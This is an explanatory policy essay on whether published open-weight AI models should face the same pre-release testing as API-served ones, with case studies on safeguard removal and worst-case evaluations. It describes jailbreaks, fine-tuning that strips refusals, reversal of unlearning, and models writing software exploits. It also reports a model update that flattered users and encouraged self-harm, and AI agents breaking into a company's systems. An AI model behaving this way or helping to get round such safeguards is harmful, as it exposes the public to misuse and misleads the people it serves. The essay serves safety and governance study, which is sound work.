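# Should published AI model weights face the same pre-release testing duties as models served through an interface? The question and the EU's systemic-risk rules

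## How does publishing weights differ from serving a model through an interface?

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model turns a question or a picture into a useful output. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model, study it and change it.

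A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on servers that it or a partner controls and let users send requests through a chat application or a programming interface (an API). Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Many large AI companies have promised to test their most capable models for severe risks before release, and EU law now requires this for some models. People disagree about whether a developer who publishes weights should have the same duty as one who serves the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, records proposals for special requirements for some open-weight models, such as more rigorous testing before release, and for special exemptions, for instance from reporting rules. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025)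 counts the EU's AI Act among the most comprehensive regulatory approaches to the subject. The Act reserves its heaviest model duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

### From fully closed to fully open

Most downloadable models are not open source, although people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its code and a licence that lets anyone change and share it under few conditions, whereas most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and the training code. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with a restrictive licence and only the code for running them, so nobody outside Meta could rebuild one from scratch. The missing parts matter much less for misuse, because anyone with the weights can run the model and retrain it. Licence terms also do little to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations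 that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes seven levels of access to AI models. At the first and most closed level, outsiders cannot use the model at all, as with Google's Flamingo. At the second, they can use it only through one application, and at the third, they can use it through an API. The fourth level also lets customers fine-tune the model through the API, training it further on their own examples while the weights stay on the company's servers. At the fifth, outsiders can download the weights, as with Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. The sixth level adds the training data and code with restrictions on use, and the seventh removes those restrictions.

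The important line is between the fourth level and the fifth. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws it there because the developer of a model on the closed side can still update filters, revoke access, monitor its use or shut it down, but can do none of these things to a copy that somebody has downloaded. The ability to modify a model is a less reliable marker, because customers of a fine-tuning API can also modify one, and sometimes remove its refusals, on a machine that the developer can switch off.

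Engineers have looked for designs that fall between publishing weights and serving a model through an interface. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) discusses splitting a model so that some of its layers run on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server. But attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden layers, and the constant traffic between device and server slows the model down. A more practical option for now is staged release, in which a developer moves through the levels of access over time. The Chinese developer Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. It had vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights last, after the safety evaluations. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues,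 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, so it is partly the company's description of itself. The framework also stresses that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are published.

### One flaw, two routes

Suppose a week after a model's release, an outside researcher shows that it can find and exploit flaws in hospital software, an ability the developer's tests missed.

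If the developer serves the model through an interface, it can add a filter the same day to block such requests. It can search its records for customers who have already made them, close those accounts and slow down others. It can also retrain the model and replace the old version for every user at once, return to the previous version, or turn the service off. These measures limit further harm, though they can't undo harm from the first week.

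Companies have used these powers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended the model for everybody because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic had rebuilt the layer around the model without fundamentally changing the model itself, as Lacsina observed in *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed*. Anthropic says the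 classifier blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The episode shows how fast a host can act, but Anthropic maintains that weaker models could do everything the Amazon researchers had shown, so the episode is weak evidence that Fable 5 was dangerous.

Now suppose the developer had published the weights. It could post a warning, release a corrected version and take down its own download page. It could also ask platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where most people look for models, to delete other copies. But it would have no list of who downloaded the file and no way to change a copy on someone else's disk, and the people who most want the dangerous ability are the least likely to install the corrected version.

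In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it within hours after realising that they had skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere, so the withdrawal failed. Nobody had shown that WizardLM 2 was harmful, and the mistake may have done no damage. The problem is worse when a model is widely downloaded. Casper and colleagues contrast OpenAI's reversal on GPT-4o with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not recall.

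| What the developer may want to do | Model served through an interface | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the model | Replace it for every user at once | Publish a new version, which holders of the old one can ignore |
| Filter requests and answers | Add or tighten filters at any time | Supply a filter with the weights, which users can switch off |
| Monitor use | Examine traffic and investigate abuse | Study modified versions that others post publicly; private copies stay out of sight |
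| Ban a user | Close the account | No account to close; at most, a claim under the licence |
| Withdraw the model | Turn it off | Delete its own copy and ask platforms to delete theirs |

The right-hand column needs two qualifications. Removing a model from the big platforms deters many casual wrongdoers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, even though a determined person will find a copy. The largest models also need expensive hardware and skilled staff to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues attribute the misuse risk from frontier models mainly to well-resourced groups. But they add that one such group can strip a model's safeguards and re-release it for everyone else.

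The middle column also slightly overstates how much control a host has. Users get past safeguards on hosted models, and a host sees requests but may not see what people do with the answers. Thieves could also steal the weights, though there was no confirmed public case of this up to December 2025. An interface lets a developer respond to misuse, but the developer may not notice in time or choose to act.

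*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) concludes that once these controls are lost, the question becomes whether anyone can still control what others build from the released model, not whether the model itself is safe. The narrower point that matters for testing is that a developer who serves a model gets further chances to catch an error its tests missed, while one who publishes the weights has to catch it before release.

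### What publication gives other people

The features that make a published model impossible to recall also give it most of its value. A hospital or law firm can run it on its own machines without sending patients' notes or clients' papers to another company. A user without a reliable internet connection can run it offline. Developers can adapt it, without paying for the original training, to a minority language or a narrow professional task that the original company had no commercial reason to serve.

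Publishing weights most obviously benefits researchers, because some work on what happens inside a model needs direct access to the weights, which an API does not provide. After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, independent groups could do safety research on a model close to the frontier without asking a company's permission. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims and test a model with the same tools that an attacker would use. This makes it more likely that someone will find a flaw, though it doesn't ensure that anyone is looking. To repeat the training, researchers would also need the data and the code.

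*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits open-weight models with spreading power and reducing single points of failure. During the Fable 5 suspension, for example, every general user lost access to the model for nearly three weeks because of a dispute in which they had no part. With a downloaded model, they could have kept working. The economic benefits are hard to quantify. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight AI in particular adds to the economy, so they relied on estimates for open-source software and open science.

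### What a developer does before release

Pre-release validation means testing a model, judging whether its risks are acceptable and recording that judgement before other people can use the model. The process has about six parts, which overlap in practice.

1. Capability tests establish whether the model can do something dangerous, such as guide work on a pathogen. Zhang lists the main methods as automated assessments, probing by experts ("red-teaming") and uplift trials, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and without it.
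2. In adversarial tests, people try to make the model misbehave, with trick prompts or, if they have the weights, by retraining it.
3. Safeguard tests measure how often the refusals and filters stop a harmful request, and how often they stop a harmless one.
4. Outside reviewers check the work. Anthropic, for instance, has promised US government partners early access both to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security and to the safeguards around them. For open-weight models Tse and colleagues want auditors to have the weights themselves, since attackers will.
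5. Somebody decides whether to go ahead. The framework by Tse and colleagues has three outcomes: full release of the weights, a restricted or staged release, and suspension.
6. The developer publishes a report, usually a "model card" that describes the model's abilities, limits and test results.

The fifth part is harder than it sounds. Zhang cites David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who testified to the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A developer who decides to proceed therefore always accepts some doubt, but one that serves the model through an interface can at least keep monitoring it.

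### Three meanings of "the same duty"

Applying the same testing duty to published weights and served models can mean three things. The duty could apply to the same models at the same moment, require the same tests, or set the same limit on how much danger a developer may expose the public to. A rule can treat the two alike in one of these respects and differently in another.

Suppose a rule requires anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of computation to test whether it helps a novice make a biological weapon, and bans release if the help is substantial. Two developers have identical weights. One serves the model behind a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, and the other publishes the weights along with the same filter. If the rule lets each developer test the product as shipped, both will pass, although anyone who downloads the second model can delete its filter.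 If the publisher must instead test what an attacker could get after deleting the filter and retraining the model, it may fail. Holding both developers to the same level of risk therefore requires different tests.

A regulator could also use the same trigger and tests for both kinds of model but set different limits, tolerating moderate help from a served model, which the developer can withdraw, and none from a published one. Tse and colleagues apply the same "red lines", meaning unacceptable outcomes, to open and closed models, but treat an open-weight model as crossing them at a lower level of capability because more people can misuse it and nobody can step in. Their limit is stricter for open weights when measured by capability, but the same for both when measured by expected harm, provided that their estimate of the extra danger is right.

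Staged release complicates the timing of a testing duty. If the duty applies only once, when a model first becomes available, a developer who opens an API in March and publishes the weights in June would have to test only in March, on a product with filters and user accounts. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected parts whenever the release mode changes, which here would mean a second round of tests before publishing the weights.

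## How well do safeguards hold on each route?

A safeguard is any measure that reduces harmful use of a model. Developers build some safeguards into the weights during training, for example by teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests or keeping a dangerous subject out of its training data. Other safeguards operate outside the weights, such as the classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5 or the records a host checks for abuse.

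Once a model's weights are published, the safeguards around them don't stop people who mean harm, such as fraudsters, because users can switch off any filter that comes with the download. Filters still help people who want them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from the French company Mistral that screens text and images against plain-language rules. A bank that runs a downloaded model may well install something like it.

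Labels on AI-generated content have the same weakness. A host can attach a watermark or a metadata tag to everything its model produces. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave the label off and, as Tse and colleagues point out, can also remove labelling that the developer built into the weights. This makes fakes harder for platforms and fact-checkers to recognise and for investigators to trace.

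A publisher could rely only on safeguards inside the weights, because only those are copied with the file. But Casper and colleagues accept that enough further training on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and they aim only to make this too onerous for most attackers. The known methods differ enormously in how difficult they make it.

### Trained refusal

Refusal training is the most familiar safeguard inside the weights. After a model has learned from a large body of text, the developer trains it again on harmful requests paired with refusals. This changes how the model responds to questions about pathogens but leaves most of what it learned about them in place, so anyone who undoes the refusal training can access that information.

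Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models online have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, which is probably the clearest case so far of serious harm from tampering with published weights.

The newest models don't seem to be much better protected. Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model whose staged release the previous section described. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that the alteration weakened the model's refusals but left it able to perform most of its normal tasks. This matters because an attacker would gain little from a model that lost its competence along with its refusals. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result,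 but the research on earlier models is consistent with it.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on ordinary, harmless question-and-answer data. Both models became more willing to answer harmful requests, though less so than after training on harmful examples. Those models are old, but Tse and colleagues (2026) still list this accidental weakening among the main accident risks of open weights. A hospital that adapts a published model to its own paperwork could weaken the refusals without noticing, and the developer's test report would no longer describe the model the hospital uses.

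### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

If refusals fail because the knowledge is still in the model, developers can try to remove it. "Unlearning" methods train a finished model until it performs badly on a chosen subject, such as the biology behind weapons, while keeping its other abilities. These methods can appear to work when the model is tested as released.

Unlearning has not held up well under retraining. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They could undo even the best methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning, a trivial amount of training, since each step is one small adjustment of the weights. This suggests that the methods mostly suppress knowledge and leave it recoverable,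 which fits Casper and colleagues' observation that developers find it hard to remove anything a model has already absorbed.

In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attempts to retrain the model for harm and adjusts the weights so that those attempts work poorly. Some defences apparently withstood long attacks in early tests. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined two prominent defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that modest changes to the attack or the test set-up could defeat them. A defence can therefore withstand every attack its designers thought of and fail against a slightly different one. This is a serious problem for any regulator that wants to give developers credit for tamper resistance, because an attacker who has the weights can keep trying variations for an unlimited time.

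### Filtering the training data

The most promising approach is to stop the model from learning the dangerous material. Models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when they process trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). If the developer removes documents about a dangerous subject before pretraining, an attacker has no hidden knowledge to recover and must teach the model the subject from scratch.

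For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. A quick screen picked out suspicious documents, and a slower classifier examined them more closely. This filtering used less than 1% of the computation that went into training the model. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on biothreat text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, roughly the length of two thousand books. That was more than ten times what the rival methods withstood, and the researchers saw no damage to unrelated abilities from the filtering.

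This is the best result in the field, although some of the people behind it also recommend the approach in Casper and colleagues' review, and it has important limits. First, *Deep Ignorance* found that a filtered model could still use dangerous material supplied while it was running, for instance through a search tool. Filtering removes what a model remembers but leaves its ability to read and reason. This gave more protection when people used chatbots mainly as reference books. Now that people routinely connect models to search engines and document collections, an attacker can look up the missing facts and needs the model mainly to make sense of them. Filtering should still help where dangerous knowledge is hard to find or exists only as experts' practical know-how.

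Filtering also works better for some dangers than for others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that removing a whole field of science or engineering from the training data can give durable protection, but removing examples of toxic language or a very narrow scientific topic does not. Hacking may be the hardest case, because the skills needed to attack a computer system overlap heavily with those needed to defend or program one. A developer could hardly remove them and still have a good coding assistant. This limitation matters because much of the alarm about open-weight models in 2026 concerns their hacking ability.

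Results also depend on how the filtering is done. Several teams sharply reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but an OpenAI study found one version of filtering ineffective for its gpt-oss models. Developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computation they used for filtering, so outsiders struggle to work out why one attempt succeeded and another failed. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* also removed many harmless documents along with the harmful ones. A stricter filter removes more useful knowledge, while a looser one misses more dangerous text. Both errors are more likely when the text is in dozens of languages.

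Nobody knows how well these findings carry over to the largest models. A 6.9-billion-parameter model is small, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether bigger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. Some experiments on inference from scattered training data suggest that a large model may also piece together information that was filtered out from many harmless documents. A developer might not discover that filtering has failed until after a long and expensive training run, and may then have to start again.

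### The safety gap grows with scale

Retraining that removes a model's safeguards matters only to the extent that the model has dangerous capabilities. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines the "safety gap" as the difference between a model's dangerous capabilities with and without its safeguards. The paper measures this gap in two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. It compares each model's answers on dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking before and after removing its safeguards, and finds that the gap is wider in larger models.

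A tiny model contains little information about pathogens, so a user who removes its refusals gets useless answers. A large model contains much more, so removing its refusals releases far more capability, even if both models refuse at the same rate in an ordinary safety test. A regulator who looks only at refusal rates could therefore miss a risk that grows from one generation to the next, which is one reason to test a modified version before publication. The toolkit's measurements are also limited, because they rely largely on benchmark questions, and doing well on those is easier than carrying out an attack.

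According to Kumari, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on tasks built on flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, and it produced complete working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders because of such abilities, produced 56. On a separate internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while the older GLM-5.2 did so in none. The safeguards on GLM-5.3 therefore had more hacking ability to restrain than those on GLM-5.2.

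These results also cast some doubt on the reassurance that only well-resourced groups can misuse the largest open models. In another of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of machine time. The work cost $20.40 at Z.ai's own interface prices. A professional researcher was in charge, so the experiment doesn't show that a novice could do it, but it does show that attackers don't always need to buy expensive hardware. Z.ai could see the activity of anyone using its interface, but other companies can also host published weights and may watch less carefully.

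### Weaknesses of interfaces

Interfaces keep the outer safeguards in place, but people get past those as well. The most common way is a "jailbreak", a prompt or series of prompts that leads a model to answer a request it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on many harmful requests, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, a non-profit safety group, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The count doesn't measure how much skill each jailbreak takes or how useful the answers are, but it is enough to show that keeping a model's weights private doesn't by itself make the model safe from misuse.

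A host can patch a jailbreak, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it may learn about the technique late, and attackers may find a new one. Still, attackers run some risk of discovery with each attempt, and their technique may soon stop working. Someone with a copy of a published model whose safeguards have been removed faces neither problem.

Some hosted safeguards hold against simple attacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, so they were comparing a rival's product with their own. The techniques they tested were also simple, and a determined attacker would try harder ones. Even so, a gap that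 large is hard to explain by bias in the choice of attacks alone. It supports the view that a developer can make casual misuse much harder by combining trained refusals with working filters, and that Z.ai did little to prevent such misuse.

Customers can also use hosted fine-tuning to weaken a model's refusals. Several of the tampering studies that Casper and colleagues cite used fine-tuning interfaces. Qi and Zeng's team, for example, used OpenAI's own service to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with a handful of harmful training examples. A host can respond by inspecting customers' training data, but Davies, Winsor and colleagues argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) that checks which examine each training example or request separately cannot reliably stop such attacks, because each one may look harmless by itself. Unlike a publisher, the host can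 also test the customer's finished model before switching it on, or refuse to offer fine-tuning for its most dangerous models.

Theft is the most complete way for an interface's safeguards to fail, because a thief who copies the weights escapes every filter and account check. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2024) identified 38 distinct ways attackers might steal weights and warned that defending against the most capable states would take security measures that did not yet exist. A government that stole weights would probably keep them to itself, whereas published weights are available to anyone. But the only safeguards left after a theft would be those inside the weights, which gives developers of closed models their own reason to invest in filtering training data.

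### GLM-5.2 and the choice of safeguards

Tests of models as shipped mix up how long safeguards can last with how hard developers try to build them. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June 2026, is an example. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, gave it tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology that can serve both medicine and weapons). According to The Next Web, the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in capability on SaferAI's tests, so it was capable enough for its compliance to be a concern.

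SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 through a hosted interface. A host can add filters that a downloaded copy lacks, so a hosted test normally shows a model's safeguards at their best. Even the hosted version refused none of the tasks, so someone with the weights would have had no refusals to remove on them. The result shows that protection was weak from the start, but it doesn't measure how well GLM-5.2's safeguards resist tampering. Because a hosted test doesn't measure this, a high refusal rate would also have revealed little about the downloaded model.

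Refusing everything also blocks legitimate users. Opus 4.7 turned away SaferAI, a legitimate tester, and defenders can be refused too when they need a model to analyse an attack. The Next Web notes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks people overstate this defensive benefit, because a criminal gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. Still, the example suggests that a lower refusal rate is not always a fault. A company that offers its model through an interface can at least try to give verified defenders a more permissive version, whereas published weights are the same for everyone.

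US government tests of GLM-5.2 gave more mixed results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that the model would help develop software exploits and that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models tested for comparison. This is milder than SaferAI's finding of no refusals in biology, probably in large part because the two used different questions. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models.

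*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) ranks nine companies on risks from the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for AI developers, and the ranking does not clearly separate open-weight companies from closed ones. Anthropic leads with 73.5, followed by OpenAI with 67.5. Z.ai, which is known for open weights, scores 59.3, almost level with xAI and well above Google's 50.9. Two other companies known for open weights, DeepSeek and Mistral, come last with 31.6 and 17.9. Z.ai also earns a B-minus for hacking, which seems inconsistent with SaferAI's result. The dashboard draws on tests such as direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm, and a model that refuses those may still help with a harmful technical task that looks like ordinary professional work.

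The differences among companies that publish weights suggest that much of the weakness in released models comes from developers' choices, which a testing duty could influence. Better refusals would protect people who use the model unmodified, including through a host, but would do much less against someone who downloads it. CAISI notes this limit in its own jailbreak results for GLM-5.2. It measured resistance to prompts, and users who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards however well they perform on that test.

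## What should be tested before weights are published?

A company that serves a model can reasonably test the whole service, with its filters and account checks, because customers can't use the model without them. A publisher who runs the same test learns only a lower bound on what downloaders can do with the model, because they can remove the filters and retrain it.

Developers have often measured only that lower bound. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier open-weight releases for reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts, which describes only the version the developer shipped. The researchers work for OpenAI and did the study while the company was preparing to publish its own weights.

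### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a regulator forbids any release that lets users complete more than 20% of a set of hazardous tasks. A developer's new model completes 3% of them with its safeguards on and 60% after testers remove the safeguards.

Under the same tasks and limit, the developer may offer this model as a service, because customers can reach only the 3%, but may not publish the weights, because anyone who downloads them can reach the 60%. If the regulator let the developer test the model as shipped before publishing it, the developer would report 3% and pass, even though a determined downloader could reach 60%.

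A less capable model might complete 2% of the tasks with safeguards and 8% without. It would pass whether hosted or published, so the stricter test wouldn't stop its developer from publishing the weights. The host's 3% could also rise. If a jailbreak lets customers complete 30% of the tasks, the service is over the limit until the host blocks the jailbreak, so a host should also have skilled people attack its safeguards before release. Removing safeguards only exposes abilities the model already has, so the 60% could rise if an attacker trained the model on hazardous material.

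### Simulating an attacker

A worst-case evaluation measures what a capable adversary could get from the weights after modifying them. Tse and colleagues describe the result as a tighter upper bound on what people could extract, but this is true only for attackers weaker than the testers. For anyone with more skill or time, the result is still a lower bound, though a much higher one. Testers must therefore first decide which attacker to imitate.

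Zhang proposes describing the attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field (such as virology), organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. He wants developers to set these before testing, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. A developer who chose them afterwards could explain away an alarming score by assuming a weaker attacker. The scheme comes from a master's project at Tsinghua University and isn't an established standard, but it would make different developers' results easier to compare.

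Tse and colleagues sort attackers more simply, by what they can do to a model. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build systems around it. The best-resourced attackers have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the developer's. A tester who imitates only ordinary users will underestimate what those users can do, because they may soon be able to download a version that a professional team has removed the safeguards from.

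The budget a test should assume an attacker has depends on the danger being tested. *Open-weight models*, a page where the research organisation Epoch AI tracks such systems, describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes. The costs were about $1,000. A test that assumes a poor attacker can therefore produce alarming results for hacking. Retraining a large model on specialist biology costs far more, so a test with a small budget would be of little use for assessing that danger.

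Testers need the weights and the ability to inspect the model's internal workings. They can then fine-tune the model, edit or delete some of its weights, compress it, or merge it with another model, as an attacker could. They also need enough time, because they can run ready-made tests in a few days, but designing new ones and repeating those that went wrong takes longer. Outside evaluators have had anything from no access before a release to more than 20 working days.

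The testers then try to bring out as much of the model's dangerous ability as they can, which researchers call elicitation. They can start by training the model to stop refusing, then train it in the dangerous subject, give it tools such as a web browser, and let it attempt each task many times. Measuring the model after each change helps show whether it already had an ability that its refusals were hiding or whether an attacker would have to add that ability through specialist training.

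Once testers have a score, they compare it with what people can already do. The difference is the release's marginal risk, and it depends heavily on which existing models they use as the baseline. Weights that anyone can already download are a better baseline than a hosted frontier model, whose safeguards stop many users from reaching its full ability. The two baselines can differ a good deal. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026.

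The final step is to judge the residual risk, which is the risk left after counting only the safeguards that an attacker can't easily remove. Filtered training data may count for something, but trained refusals should count for very little because people can easily undo them. Tse and colleagues add that estimates of residual risk are more uncertain for published weights than for a model behind an interface, and that developers should report this uncertainty with their estimates.

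### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI ran the first prominent evaluation of this kind on gpt-oss-120b, which it published in August 2025. It tested whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than they could get elsewhere.

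Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. They assumed this attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch. Their method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system to imitate the attack. The system has a model attempt many tasks and rewards the answers the trainers want.

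They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost 0%, and the model kept its general ability, as measured by a test of graduate-level science. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and gave it expert data, including laboratory protocols with mistakes that another OpenAI model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

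The results below come from the paper and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Their scores differ a little because they used slightly different versions of the model.

| Test | Human comparison | gpt-oss-120b after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | Experts score about 20% | Above the experts |
| Specialist "tacit" knowledge of laboratory work | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two |
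| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Median expert scores 42% | Below the median expert |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Expert at the 80th percentile scores 36.4% | Below that expert |
| Professional hacking challenges | None | 3 percentage points below OpenAI's o3 |
| Full attacks on a simulated network | None | 0% without help, like every model tested |

The long biology questions are a real example of the same problem as the invented case. The released model scored about zero on them because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it beat the experts. A test of the model as released would have shown almost no ability on the questions where it was strongest.

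In the hacking tests, by contrast, the original model never refused, so there were no refusals to remove, and the specialist training made little difference. Most of the model's failures had general causes, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

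OpenAI compared these results with o3, a leading hosted model that it had already placed below High, and with open-weight models from three Chinese developers. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3 on most tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran its own tests and found that the model scored about the same as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model didn't reach High, and the company published the weights.

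OpenAI acknowledges a bias in its comparison with other open models. It gave gpt-oss malicious fine-tuning but left the rivals unmodified, so the rivals' scores probably understate their worst case. This strengthens the finding that gpt-oss added little to biological risk. But the finding also depended on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's models, then Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 came out partway through. Their scores supported the conclusion that gpt-oss didn't significantly advance what open models could do, although gpt-oss itself had become no safer. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach High, so they recommend judging absolute risk as well.

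### The outside review

Before the release, OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its method. OpenAI says they made 22 recommendations and it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on finding errors in protocols and built a test from protocols unavailable online. It turned down an urgent request to apply stronger software scaffolding (the code that runs a model repeatedly and manages its work) to every test, because it expected little further gain.

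METR (2025) published its own account of the review, which shows how limited it was. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. It first gave the reviewers a draft of the method and results from a different model, o4-mini. OpenAI didn't ask METR whether to publish the weights. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval for the account. It removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions stayed the same. Within those limits, the review seems to have worked fairly well. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six urgent recommendations and part of the sixth.

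That sixth recommendation was to explain what score would make a model High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, the test on published protocols. OpenAI's decision therefore depended heavily on that one benchmark. One urgent recommendation, which OpenAI rejected, was to drop it because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. Outsiders can check the scores but not the decision OpenAI based on them, and a regulator enforcing a risk limit would need to see both.

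OpenAI's simulated attacker also did not represent companies that retrain the model without bad intentions. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own research and publishes the result for others to build on. OpenAI treated this case as outside the study, though such a company might have better data and more money than the simulated attacker.

### Few developers do the same

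OpenAI hoped that other developers would build on its method. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review published by the RAND Corporation, suggest that this kind of testing remains rare. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches for risks specific to open weights that tests designed for closed models miss. They examined developers' evaluations of 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none.

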